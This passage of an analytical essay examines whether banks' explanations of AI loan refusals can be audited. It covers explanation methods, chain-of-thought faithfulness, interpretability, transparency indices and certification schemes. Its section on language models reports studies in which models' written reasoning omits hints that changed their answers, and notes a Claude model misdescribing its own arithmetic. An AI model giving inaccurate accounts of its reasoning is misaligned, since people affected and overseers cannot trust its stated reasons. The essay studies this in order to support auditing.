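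| Change one factor alone | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley values | ½ | ½ |
| Remove income, then history | 1 | 0 |
| Remove history, then income | 0 | 1 |

Every row is correct by its own method, so a bank that must name the main reason can defend either factor. This matters most when the bank would rather not mention one of them. Suppose the rule refused people with low incomes in certain postcodes. The bank could remove income first, attribute the refusal entirely to income, and never mention the postcode.

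The bank also has a choice with Shapley values, because it picks the comparison applicant. If it compares her with someone who has the same low income but a long history, swapping in her income changes nothing in either order, so income gets 0 and history gets 1.

The complete explanation under this rule is that the bank refused her because her income was low and her history was short, and fixing either would have been enough. The difficulty comes from asking for a ranking or a single main reason. But the reasons for a complex model's decision rarely fit into one sentence, so the model's owner usually has to choose what to leave out.

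### Choosing among explanations

Popular post hoc methods compute different things. LIME fits a simple model to the complex model's behaviour around one case, while SHAP estimates Shapley values. Gradient methods measure how much the output changes when an input changes slightly.

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 21 had often seen explanation methods give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. One had seen a loan refusal where a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

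The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. The methods disagreed more on the records of German loan applicants, which have 20 facts per person, than on the COMPAS data, which have seven. On news articles, where every word is a factor, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words.

One of their measures overstates how much the methods agree. It counts how many of the top five factors two methods share, but any two lists of five chosen from COMPAS's seven factors must share at least three, so even random lists would score at least 60%. But LIME and a version of SHAP agreed closely on images, so the methods don't always conflict.

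Krishna and colleagues also showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to choose. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes letting developers control how much explanations disagree when they train a model. That would make the explanations more consistent, but two methods can agree on the wrong factor.

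An engineer debugging her own model can try several methods and use whatever helps. A bank defending a refusal has a different interest. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that when the parties' interests conflict, the provider can pick an explanation that nobody can contest. It can do this through its choice of method, the method's settings, the model itself or the comparison data:

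- With a common type of complex model, each applicant in the German loan data had more than 100 different counterfactual explanations.
- Fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for another model trained on the same data.
- On a medical dataset, two models agreed on 94% of predictions, but SHAP could explain the same prediction differently for each.

The bank can exploit any of this without lying. Bordt and colleagues conclude that a complicated model has no unique true reason for a decision. The two-factor rule supports their conclusion, since even for a rule that simple, the main reason depends on the explanation method.

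An explanation can be false even when there is no single correct explanation. If a model gives almost no weight to credit history, a rejection letter that lists credit history as the reason is wrong by every method in the table. Bordt and colleagues accept that tests can rule out unreasonable methods. An auditor can realistically aim to catch false reasons, even if she can't say which true reason is best.

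### Ninety-five per cent accurate

The bank could instead report how often a simple stand-in, such as the imitation model behind its letters, reaches the same decision as the real model. Suppose the stand-in matches the real model on 950 of 1,000 applications, but all 50 mismatches are among the refusals.

| Model's decision | Applicants | Stand-in agrees | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 900 | 900 | 100% |
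| Refuse | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| All | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

The bank can truthfully advertise that the stand-in is 95% accurate, but it matches the model's decision for only half of the refused applicants, the people to whom the bank owes reasons. The stand-in would have approved the other 50, so it cannot explain why the model refused them.

A stand-in that approved everybody would still score 90%, though it would be wrong about every refused applicant.

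An auditor can deal with this by asking for the figure for refusals alone, and perhaps for particular groups, such as low earners. But even 100% agreement would not show that the stand-in uses the same factors as the model.

### What outsiders can test

Refused applicants might pool their letters and look for contradictions. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) calculates how many cases the applicants would need. It treats an individual explanation as a simple rule and a region of similar cases where the rule is supposed to hold. For example, the bank might say that it refuses nearly everyone whose income and debts are close to the applicant's.

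To test the claim, the group needs to find other people in that region and see the bank's decisions about them. If the region contains one applicant in 1,000, a pool of 1,000 letters will include only about one from that region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the number of cases needed is roughly inversely proportional to the region's share of the population.

The share of people an explanation covers can be tiny. In one constructed example, the line between approval and refusal is curved, but the explanations have to use straight lines. For certain people, any explanation is either wrong for at least a sixth of the region it covers or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the population, where d is the number of facts about each person. With 20 facts, that maximum is about one person in 1.2 billion.

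Explanations may be much easier to check with real loan data. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg say that one existing method, Anchors, can give explanations that outsiders can audit when the data is a table with few columns. They conclude that with many columns, groups of users cannot verify explanations from decisions and letters alone, and an auditor needs more access to the model.

The simplest form of access is permission to submit invented applications and see the results. Explanations can make these queries more efficient. *XAudit* (2022) considers an auditor checking whether a model is sensitive to a particular fact, such as a postcode. If the model adds up weighted facts, the auditor needs only one counterfactual explanation, which gives the smallest change that would reverse the decision. That change alters every fact that has any weight, so if the postcode stays the same, the postcode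 has no weight. But the bank supplies the counterfactual, and a false one would mislead the auditor.

Bordt and colleagues would have an auditor ignore the bank's explanations. Once she can query the model, she can run her own set of applicants through it and compare how it treats different groups. This is good advice for finding discrimination, but it is less useful for enforcing a promise to give applicants true reasons, because for that she has to judge the reasons in the bank's letter.

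Querying a system cannot always show whether an explanation of its decision is true. A bank's system might check income, then credit history, and stop at the first failure, while a rival's runs the same checks in reverse order. Both would refuse the same people, so no number of queries could tell the systems apart. But if an applicant fails both checks, the first system refuses her because of her income and the second because of her credit history.

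An auditor would need the source code or a log of the system's steps to know which reason it actually used. She could check a justification, in ISO/IEC's sense, by querying the system, because a justification only has to be sufficient for the decision. She may need the log to catch what the ACM calls a rationalisation.

She should also change factors in combination. If she raises only the applicant's income, this system still rejects the application because of the applicant's history, and if she lengthens only the history, it still rejects the application because of the income. Testing one factor at a time would suggest that neither mattered. With 20 factors, each either changed or unchanged, there are about a million combinations, which a computer can test quickly for a typical credit model.

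### Readable models and the replies to Rudin

Rudin's proposal to use inherently interpretable models would make much of this work unnecessary. An auditor who had the bank's rule could apply it to past applications and check whether the results match the bank's decisions.

Machine learning can produce such models. Rudin describes an algorithm, CORELS, which looks for the list of if-then rules that minimises the share of wrong predictions plus a penalty for each rule. The penalty keeps the list short. If it is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only when the rule cuts the share of wrong predictions by at least one percentage point.

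Models with fewer inputs also leave less room for clerical mistakes. If staff mistype 1% of entries, a form with 130 entries, roughly what COMPAS needs, has about a 73% chance of containing at least one mistake (1 − 0.99^130), compared with about 3% for a form with three entries.

*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) gives a reason to expect that an accurate readable model often exists. Many different models can fit the same data about equally well, so developers can look for a readable one among them. A bank could also choose between two equally accurate rules, only one of which uses postcodes, but anyone who saw the chosen rule would know whether it used them.

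Rudin suggests two possible mandates for high-stakes decisions. The stronger would forbid a black box when an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker would require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

The weaker mandate would be easier to enforce, because anyone can see whether the organisation has published a figure. A bank might build a poor interpretable model to make its black box look necessary, but an auditor with the same data could try to build a better one. The stronger mandate is hardest to enforce when a bank claims that no good interpretable model exists, because an auditor's failure to find one doesn't show that the bank is right.

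Rudin accepts that interpretable models have drawbacks. They take more expert time, and finding the best short rule is a hard computational problem. A company that charges for each prediction could also lose its business if customers could apply a published rule themselves.

A different objection is that an explanation can be useful without being faithful. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) points out that people rely on human experts whose explanations often don't match how they reached their judgments. It cites a study in which radiologists working with AI were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at identifying lung lesions when the system highlighted the relevant parts of the scan. In another study, explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change.

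Rudin is sceptical of highlighted images as explanations. In one of her examples, the highlighting that supposedly shows why a picture is of a Siberian husky looks almost the same as the highlighting for a transverse flute. Hatherley and colleagues acknowledge studies in which explanations increased over-reliance on AI or worsened the combined performance of people and AI.

I expect both sides are right about different cases. A hospital can measure whether highlighting improves diagnoses, and if it does, the hospital has a good reason to use it even if nobody knows how faithful it is. The refused applicant needs the true reason, because she will act on it or use it to challenge the bank. She and the bank also don't share a goal, while a radiologist and the maker of a scan-reading tool largely do.

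Bordt and colleagues thought interpretable models would be harder to manipulate, but in 2022 they knew of no research that had tested them where interests conflict. Rudin's case for using such models is strongest when the data are tables of meaningful facts, so it offers little help with large language models.

### When a language model gives its own reasons

Suppose a bank uses a language model to read loan applications. Many such models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before giving an answer. This text looks like an explanation. In 2025, Anthropic researchers tested whether it reflects what actually led to the answer by planting known influences.

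*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes that experiment and repeats it on other models. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to one of the answers. If the model switches to that answer, they conclude that the hint influenced it and check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint. Anthropic's team used six kinds of hint. Young reports that when a hint had changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

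The unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than the faithful reasoning, so detail is not a sign that reasoning is faithful. Training the models to get answers right made their reasoning only modestly more faithful, and the improvement levelled off. When training led them to exploit the hints more often, this appeared in their reasoning less than 2% of the time.

Newer models have since replaced both. Young tested 12 models with published weights on 498 questions and found 10,276 cases where a hint changed the answer. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, and rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. The rate also varied with the type of hint, and was 79.4% for hints from an improperly obtained answer key but only 35.5% for hints claiming that the model had given the same answer before.

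These percentages depend heavily on how the researcher measures them. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, nearly twice its earlier result, possibly because Young's hints were more explicit and the criterion for counting a hint as mentioned was broader. On identical cases, a second way of classifying the reasoning raised the overall figure from 69.7% to 82.6%. If a standard set a pass mark of 80%, the same results would fail under one classification and pass under the other.

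An applicant might not see the chain of thought at all. In a rougher keyword search, Young found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that models suppress the information, although some final answers may have been too brief to include it. Either way, a bank that copied only the final answer into its letter would leave out any acknowledgment that appeared only in the chain of thought.

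An auditor could adapt the test to loans by adding a note to an invented application saying that the branch manager expects a refusal. If the recommendation changes from approval to refusal and the letter mentions only income, the letter has left out a factor that changed the recommendation. The auditor doesn't need access to the model's internals, but she will catch only the kinds of influence she thinks to test.

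*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for unfaithful reasoning without planting hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions, with a different argument each time. For example, an auditor might ask whether one applicant is a greater risk than another, then ask again with the names swapped. If the model answers yes both times and argues sensibly for each answer, the arguments probably did not determine the answers. Models trained to reason at length did better in the study but were still not entirely faithful.

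Visible reasoning may also become scarcer. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that models increasingly solve hard problems without it.

### Looking for the cause inside the model

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study a model's internal computation, and one of their main techniques is to change part of it and see how the output changes. Suppose a language model recommends refusing the applicant, but recommends approval when a researcher raises the income in her file. The researcher runs the original file again and replaces the internal values at one point in the network with those from the higher-income run. If the recommendation changes to approval, that part of the network carried information that affected the decision. By repeating this at other points, the researcher can map a set of connected parts, called a circuit,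 that helps to produce the result.

This is better evidence than finding information about income somewhere in the network, since the model might not use that information. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) stresses that a statement such as "this circuit computes a function" is a causal claim, so it needs causal evidence.

Interventions can therefore establish that a particular part of a model influenced a particular output, but it is much harder to show that nothing else did. A circuit may produce the behaviour in the researcher's tests and still omit backup routes that matter in other cases. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reports that current methods explain only a fraction of model behaviour.

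Barez and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a team that examines 30% of a model's computation and finds no circuit for deception. One could still exist in the other 70%. They want researchers to state how much of the computation they examined, and to write that they found no such circuit in that part instead of writing that none exists. A bank that said its model ignored postcodes would need the same qualification.

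According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), many incompatible explanations of the same computation can fit the same observations and then make different predictions about new cases. This is a worse problem than the one with the two-factor loan rule, where all the answers were true at once.

Barez and colleagues describe attempts to explain how neural networks perform group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. Researchers proposed an explanation in 2023. Others argued in 2024 that it was incomplete and offered an alternative, and a 2025 study found both incomplete. Since experts needed three attempts at a single well-defined task, an auditor should be cautious about any account that claims to explain completely why a language model refused a loan.

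She could still use these methods to catch a false denial. If the bank says that postcodes played no part, one well-designed intervention might prove it wrong. But she would need the model's parameters, and a bank that rents a model over the internet probably doesn't have them.

### Which duties can an auditor check now?

The table assumes that the bank has kept the applicant's data and the version of the model that it used for her.

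| Duty | How to check it | Access needed | Checkable now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give every refused applicant a reason | Compare the letters with the list of refusals | The bank's records | Yes |
| Tell her a change that would have secured the loan | Resubmit her application with that change | Queries to the whole decision system | Yes |
| Follow a published rule | Apply the rule to past applications | The rule, the applications and the decisions | Yes |
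| Report a stand-in's accuracy for refusals | Count the matches again | Both sets of decisions | Yes |
| Cite only factors that affected the decision | Vary the factors, alone and together | Queries, and sometimes logs or source code | Mostly, for ordinary credit models |
| Name the most important factor | Repeat the calculation | Queries, comparison data and the method's settings | Only if the duty fixes the method and the comparison |
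| Disclose everything that influenced a language model | Plant known influences and look for omissions | Queries and the text it produces | Can catch a breach, but not prove compliance |
| Give the complete internal cause of a language model's output | Intervene in its computation | The model's parameters | No |

An enforceable duty could start with the second row, since one query shows whether an income 5,000 higher would have secured the loan. The duty should also specify which changes count, because a bank with many true counterfactuals to choose from might otherwise cite a change the applicant can't make, such as being ten years older.

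The applicant can run a version of this test herself by earning the extra 5,000 and applying again, though by then the bank may be using a different model.

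## Who checks whether the promises are kept?

An auditor with the right access could already test much of what a bank tells refused applicants, but someone has to appoint the auditor and the bank has to grant that access. There are currently three kinds of checks on voluntary promises about AI: researchers score companies on what they publish, companies fill in questionnaires about themselves, and certification bodies audit companies that pay them.

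### Stanford's transparency scores

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers from Stanford and other American universities, gives companies that train foundation models a transparency score out of 100. A bank that wants a language model to read loan applications could consult the index before choosing a supplier, though it doesn't cover banks themselves.

Each point depends on a yes-or-no question, called an indicator, such as whether the company discloses how much energy it used to train its model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) has 34 indicators on the resources that went into a model, 30 on the model and its release, and 36 on how people use it afterwards. Each indicator comes with notes on what earns the point and an example of an adequate answer.

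The team asked 23 companies for reports, and seven agreed. For six others that it considered too important to leave out, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, the team compiled reports itself from what they had published. Two researchers scored every answer separately. They agreed in 89.4% of the 1,300 cases and settled the rest by discussion. The companies could then respond, and their clarifications and corrections raised the average score by almost ten points.

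| Edition | Companies scored | Source of the information | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Researchers' searches | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Companies' own reports | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Seven companies' reports, and researchers' searches on the other six | 41 | 95 |

The fall from 58 to 41 exaggerates the decline. For the 2025 edition, which appears to be the latest, the team wrote 55 new indicators, kept only nine unchanged and made several others stricter. It also scored four companies for the first time, and they averaged less than 22. The average for the nine companies scored in both years fell only from about 55 to about 49. Among these companies, IBM rose by 31 points to 95, while Meta fell by 29 and Mistral by 37.

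Some companies became more secretive. In 2024, AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data and OpenAI named its computing provider, but neither repeated its disclosure in 2025. Both were free to stop because the disclosures were voluntary.

A company's score also depends on whether it writes its own report. Companies that did so in 2025 averaged 54, and the others averaged 25. Companies that cooperate may be more open to begin with, but they can also disclose information that outsiders could not find. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024), for which every company it scored wrote its own report, found that companies released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. The Index can therefore get companies to release information as well as measure what they have already published. But the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit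 a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

### Hardly any points for explanations

None of the 100 indicators in the first two editions of the Foundation Model Transparency Index is about explanations. The full list, in the 2023 paper of the same name, includes one on whether the company has rigorously evaluated its model's "trustworthiness". A company could earn that point by evaluating interpretability or explainability, but also by evaluating robustness or calibration (whether answers the model gives with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time).

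Another of the original indicators came closer to the refused applicant's problem. It covered whether users receive a justification when the company bans them or restricts their use of the model for breaking its rules. A good justification would say which rule the user broke, when, and how, but a company could also earn the point by stating that it gives none. That makes sense for an index of transparency, because the public learns the company's policy either way. But the difference matters to a banned user, and the score doesn't show whether the company gives justifications.

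The 2025 edition replaced that indicator with others, such as whether the company publishes statistics on how often it enforces its rules. It also merged the trustworthiness indicators into a group about risks. No one-line definition in the new list mentions explaining an output. The closest one covers whether users can see the "intermediate tokens" that a model generates before its answer, which include its chain of thought. The definition does not require this text to be faithful, so a company could earn the point with a model whose written reasoning regularly leaves out what determined its answers.

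So at most one indicator in 100 has much to do with explanations. The bank can learn a great deal from IBM's score of 95 about how IBM built its Granite model, but almost nothing about whether Granite can give a true reason for recommending a refusal.

In the team's defence, nobody can yet fully explain these models' outputs, so companies have no complete explanations to disclose. But researchers already plant hints in questions and count how often a model's reasoning mentions using them. The team could ask for less by adding an indicator for whether the developer has run such a test and published the result and the method.

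### Promises to the White House

The Index scores companies on disclosures that most of them never promised to make. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies eight commitments that the White House obtained from 15 AI companies in 2023, on subjects such as testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting them from theft and reporting their limitations. Apple signed in July 2024.

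Wang and colleagues broke the eight commitments into 30 indicators, using the White House's own wording. They then looked for evidence that each company had done what each indicator described, using only material the companies had released by the end of 2024. A company scored 1 on an indicator if the researchers found sufficient evidence, and 0 if they found too little or none.

The companies scored 53.3% on average. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple lowest, at 13.3%. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69.0%, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 44.6%. Both groups had more than 15 months to act, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories were already doing more of what the White House asked. If so, their higher scores don't show that the promises changed anything.

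As with the Index, two researchers separately scored whether each company had shown that it kept each promise. They studied the same documents but agreed only 75.6% of the time. Wang and colleagues partly blame the wording of the commitments. The companies had promised, for instance, to work on "empowering trust and safety teams" and "protecting children", without saying what either would involve. A promise to make AI "understandable" is also vague, so researchers would probably agree no more often on whether a company had kept it.

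Vague wording mostly helped the companies, because the researchers gave credit for any constructive step that met a minimum standard. Meta earned the point on child safety by working with child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. All 16 companies earned the point for joining an information-sharing forum because they belonged to a government-run consortium. The commitment on labelling AI-generated audio and images scored highest, at 92.2%, partly because companies that make no such content passed automatically.

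Secrecy lowered the scores. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to report publicly, so a company could have kept the others and still scored 0. This may partly explain the worst result, which was for protecting model weights (a model's parameters) from theft, where eleven companies scored 0 and the average was about 17%. Companies have good reasons not to describe their security in detail. But Wang and colleagues point out that at least one company met each indicator in this area, so the others could probably have disclosed more without weakening their security.

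Some companies disclosed more when researchers asked. By the end of 2025, eight of the 13 companies in the Index had described how they protect their model weights, and Wan and colleagues say the Index prompted some of these disclosures.

None of the White House commitments required companies to explain a model's outputs, but the study is still good evidence about voluntary promises in general. The companies made these promises in public and with unusually powerful backing, but the White House set up no mechanism for monitoring them. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what would count as fulfilment, apply only to companies able to fulfil them, and require a public report, for example after six months. A bank could easily adopt the last idea by promising to report twice a year how many applicants it refused, how many received a reason, and how many of those reasons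 it had tested against the model.

### The Hiroshima questionnaire

A public report of this kind already exists for developers of advanced AI. The G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies, agreed a voluntary code of conduct in 2023 through its Hiroshima AI Process. According to the UK government (2024), the G7 then asked the OECD to find ways to monitor how organisations apply the code. The OECD launched the resulting questionnaire in February 2025.

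The questions follow the code's 11 actions. CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* lists the subjects as risk identification, information security, transparency, governance, content authentication, safety research and the advancement of human and global interests. The OECD publishes the answers in full and encourages organisations to update them every year.

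The first 19 responses to the Hiroshima AI reporting framework appeared in April 2025, according to *Reporting Framework*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. The first round eventually produced 25, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. Zawya's *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Fujitsu and NTT among the participants. A second version of the framework also invites organisations that deploy advanced AI, so a bank that used a language model to assess loans could now take part.

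The original questionnaire treats explainability as a subject for research. It asks how the organisation advances research and investment in areas including explainability, interpretability, security, fairness and robustness, so a company can answer by describing its research projects. The transparency section asks about published information on what a system can do, where it fails and how people should use it. The questionnaire doesn't ask whether a person affected by an output can find out why the system produced it.

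The framework also does not require an outside auditor to confirm the answers. CADE reports that the OECD lists participants on its website but emphasises that this is neither an endorsement nor a certification. According to the OECD, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others helped develop the framework and committed in advance to using it. These companies know best what they could report, but they also had an interest in keeping embarrassing questions out of the framework.

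Publishing the answers provides some check, because an employee, a customer or a rival can notice a false one. But people outside the company can only do this if the answer is specific. Nobody can contradict a bank that writes that it "invests in explainability". If the bank instead writes that every refusal letter names the factor that weighed most, an applicant can disprove it with a single letter that gives no reason.

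Companies seem more willing to accept this kind of reporting than scoring. Microsoft declined to take part in the 2025 Index but answered the OECD's questions. Anthropic also answered the OECD's questions, but for the Index it left the Stanford team to compile its report and then commented on the result. One likely reason is that the OECD does not rank respondents, so a company has less to lose from a thin answer. The framework may get information from organisations that would refuse to be graded, but it gives them little incentive to improve.

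### Who receives the explanations?

A company can truthfully report that it uses explainability methods even if no customer ever sees an explanation. For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2020), Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about 50 people at roughly 30 organisations about how the organisations used explanations of their models. Most of the explanations went to machine-learning engineers, who used them to find faults, and few reached the people the models affected.

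Some of the researchers worked with the Partnership on AI, which had declared four years earlier that people should be able to understand and interpret AI systems. This tenet doesn't specify which people, so explanations given only to engineers could satisfy it, and the study doesn't show that any member of the Partnership broke it. But few readers of the tenet would have guessed that explanations mostly stayed inside the company.

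The study predates today's chatbots, which give reasons to anyone who asks, so its finding may no longer hold for every kind of explanation. The finding probably matters more for credit models, where the bank still decides whether to pass on what its engineers know. The interviews with data scientists that Krishna and colleagues published in 2022 covered how specialists choose between conflicting explanations, so they don't show whether the finding still holds. To find out what happens now, researchers would have to ask refused applicants what the banks told them.

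### An audit under ISO/IEC 42001

In certification, an outside auditor checks the company. The main certifiable standard for organisations that build or use AI is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, procedures and reviews an organisation uses to manage its work on AI.

To get a certificate, the bank would first define its scope, which might cover all its AI or only certain activities. If the scope included only the team that runs its customer-service chatbot, the auditors would not look at lending, and a customer who saw the certificate might not realize that lending was left out.

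If the scope includes lending, the bank assesses the risks of its credit model and its possible effects on individuals and society. It then chooses controls, which are measures for managing those risks. The standard has an annex of 38 controls, and the bank must compare its own choice with this list and justify any that it leaves out. Several bear on explanations:

- The bank assesses and documents how a system could affect individuals.
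- It decides what technical documentation users, partners and authorities each need, and provides it.
- It decides when the system should keep event logs, which must at least cover the time it is in use.
- It determines what information users need, and gives it to them.

None of these controls requires the bank to explain why it refused a particular applicant. The standard's guidance suggests transparency and explainability as possible objectives, but the bank decides whether to adopt them and how to define them. The "user" in the last control may also be the loan officer rather than the applicant.

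Before the outside auditors arrive, the bank must audit itself, and its senior managers must review how the system is working. The certification body then audits the bank in two stages. In the first, the auditors read the bank's documents and judge whether it is ready. In the second, they interview staff and sample records to see whether the bank does what its documents say. The bank must deal with any serious failing before it can be certified, and the person who decides whether to certify it must not have taken part in the audit. A certificate lasts three years, with a shorter surveillance audit at least once a year.

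The general rules for certification bodies are in ISO/IEC 17021-1, which covers audits of every kind of management system, from food safety to information security. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds requirements for AI, including what the audit team needs to know about AI and how much time an audit should take. An auditor who has never heard of post hoc explanations, or who has only one afternoon for the credit department, won't ask how the bank tested its explanations.

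### Why a certificate can cover false letters

Better auditors still audit the management system. Suppose the bank's procedure requires its engineers to test the explanation method before release, record the result and obtain a manager's signature. The engineers find that the imitation model agrees with the real one on 95% of applications. They record the figure, and the manager signs.

The auditors ask for the procedure, the test report and the signature. The bank has all three, so they can properly conclude that it follows its procedure. But as the earlier example showed, a stand-in that matches the real model on 95% of all decisions can differ from it on about half of the refusals, and even where the two match, an explanation based on the stand-in may give the wrong factor. The bank would therefore keep its certificate while continuing to send letters that give false reasons.

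A good auditor might still catch this. Under ISO/IEC 42001, an organisation is expected to make its objectives measurable where practicable and to monitor whether it achieves them. If the bank's objective is for every letter to state the actual reason for the refusal, the auditor can ask how the bank measures that. Agreement between two models is clearly the wrong measure, and she could report a failing. If the objective is merely to "promote explainability", she has much less to check. An auditor can therefore use the standard to hold a bank to its own promise, but a bank that promises less is easier to certify.

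The general rules for certification bodies reflect this limit by forbidding a certified company to put the mark on a product or use it in any way that suggests the product itself has passed. A bank may say that it has a certified AI management system, but not that its credit model is certified, let alone its letters.

An AI company can have a certified process and still produce a model that gives unfaithful explanations. In January 2025, Anthropic announced that it had obtained certification under ISO/IEC 42001, which concerns how a company manages its work on AI. Two months later, its researchers reported that a Claude model had misdescribed how it added 36 and 59. The finding doesn't discredit the certificate, since a well-managed company should be looking for such faults. But the certificate is not evidence that Claude's explanations are true.

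### IEEE's certificate for products

IEEE's certification programme, CertifAIEd, comes closer to what the applicant needs because it can assess a particular product, service or system. According to IEEE, its criteria cover transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. The programme also certifies individual professionals, but that certification does not assess the systems they work on.

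IEEE's *AI Ethics Certification* describes four steps. First, an authorised assessor and the client meet and agree on the scope. They then draw up a profile of the product's ethical risks, which the assessor uses to identify the criteria that apply. Next, the client collects evidence that the product meets each criterion and submits it in a document called a Case for Ethics. Finally, a separate certifier reviews this document and the related material, issues the certificate and adds the product to a public register.

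The transparency criteria rest on six factors that promote transparency and three that hinder it. IEEE (2022) sets them out in a specification that it expressly says is not an IEEE standard. Three of the nine would be particularly useful to an assessor looking at the bank's letters:

- "Confidence in system behavior" concerns whether people can know in advance how the whole system will act, for instance by simulating it or working through hypothetical cases. The bank could satisfy much of this by showing what its system does with invented applicants.
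- "Behavioral obfuscation" includes any attempt to deceive or manipulate people. A letter that the bank knew to be false would count.
- "Protection of trade secrets" covers the possibility that a company hides how its system works in order to protect its intellectual property. Most industry frameworks treat trade secrecy as a reason to limit transparency, whereas IEEE lists it among the things that get in the way.

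The specification also treats fear of liability as an obstacle, because it can lead a company to release the bare minimum of information. An example is a refusal letter with no explanation except that the application "did not meet our criteria".

CertifAIEd therefore has better criteria than ISO/IEC 42001 for assessing the system itself, but it shares two of that standard's weaknesses. First, the client helps decide which criteria apply, so a certificate need not cover transparency at all. Peter Weinelt, a senior official of the City of Vienna, says in a testimonial on IEEE's website that the city had one of its programs certified for reasons of data security and data protection. Second, the client gathers the evidence. If the bank submits its 95% test as proof that its letters are accurate, the certifier can reject the test as inadequate, but she may never see the letters that would show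 the extent of the errors.

### Who pays, and what the auditor sees

Under both schemes, the organisation that wants a certificate pays for it. ISO/IEC 17021-1 acknowledges that this threatens the auditor's impartiality. A bank can choose among competing certification bodies, and it has little reason to pick one known for rerunning credit models. To limit the danger, the rules forbid a certification body from advising a client on building the management system it will certify, and a national accreditation body can check the certification body's work. But the auditor still earns more from a client that returns after three years than from one that leaves.

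The separation is less clear in CertifAIEd. The assessor explains the requirements to the client and comments on the evidence before the client submits its final case. This is a sensible way to obtain a complete file, but an assessor who has helped improve a file is badly placed to reject it, so the separate certifier is the more important safeguard. IEEE also advertises the certificate as a way to reduce liability and "project an image of responsibility", and a company can want both without caring what refused applicants learn.

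Academic scorers avoid this conflict because the companies they score don't hire them to do it, but they have others, since AI researchers often move between universities and companies. Klyman, who worked on both the Index and the White House study, joined Google in October 2025. Wan and colleagues disclosed this, stated that the 2025 scores were final before he left, and had another team member review his work.

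The scorers' greater weakness is that they see only what a company publishes or chooses to tell them. They can also miss some of that information. For the six companies that sent no report in 2025, the Index team searched the public material both by hand and with an AI agent. The agent found relevant information that the researchers had missed on an average of 13 indicators per company, and missed information they had found on eight. The team combined the results before scoring. For the 2023 edition, the researchers searched only by hand, so some of the zeros they gave then may have been oversights.

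A certification auditor can enter a bank's offices, question staff and ask for internal records. In principle, she could see everything needed to check a refusal letter, including the applicant's data, the logs and the model. But ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't require her to run the model, and the contract with the bank determines how many days she has. If the bank rents its model from a supplier, she may be able to inspect their agreement but not the model.

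The public usually sees even less than the auditor. A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate normally shows the certificate but not the audit report. A refused applicant can learn that the bank passed, but not which records the auditors sampled or whether they looked at any letters. By contrast, Wan and colleagues publish every company's report and score, and Wang and colleagues publish a justification for each of their 480 judgments, so readers can identify exactly where they disagree.

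### Which breaches would each check catch?

The table lists five ways a bank could break a promise to explain its decisions. It assumes that scorers have extended their work to banks and that an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers lending.

| Breach | Scoring from public information | Self-reporting | Certification of the management system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes nothing about how its model works | Yes | Only if the bank admits it | Yes, if the bank's own policy requires publication |
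| Sends refused applicants no reasons | No, unless applicants come forward | Only if the bank admits it | Yes, if its procedures require letters |
| Keeps no logs of the system in use | No | Only if the bank admits it | Yes, unless it has justified leaving out that control |
| Sends letters that name the wrong factor | No | No, if the bank itself hasn't noticed | Only if the auditors test the letters against the model |
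| Uses a language model whose stated reasons leave out what influenced it | Only if the scorers can test the same model themselves | No, if the bank hasn't tested for it | Only if the bank has promised to test for it, or the auditors do |

A CertifAIEd assessment of the lending system would be more likely to detect the last two breaches, but only if the transparency criteria applied and the certifier required evidence from real letters.

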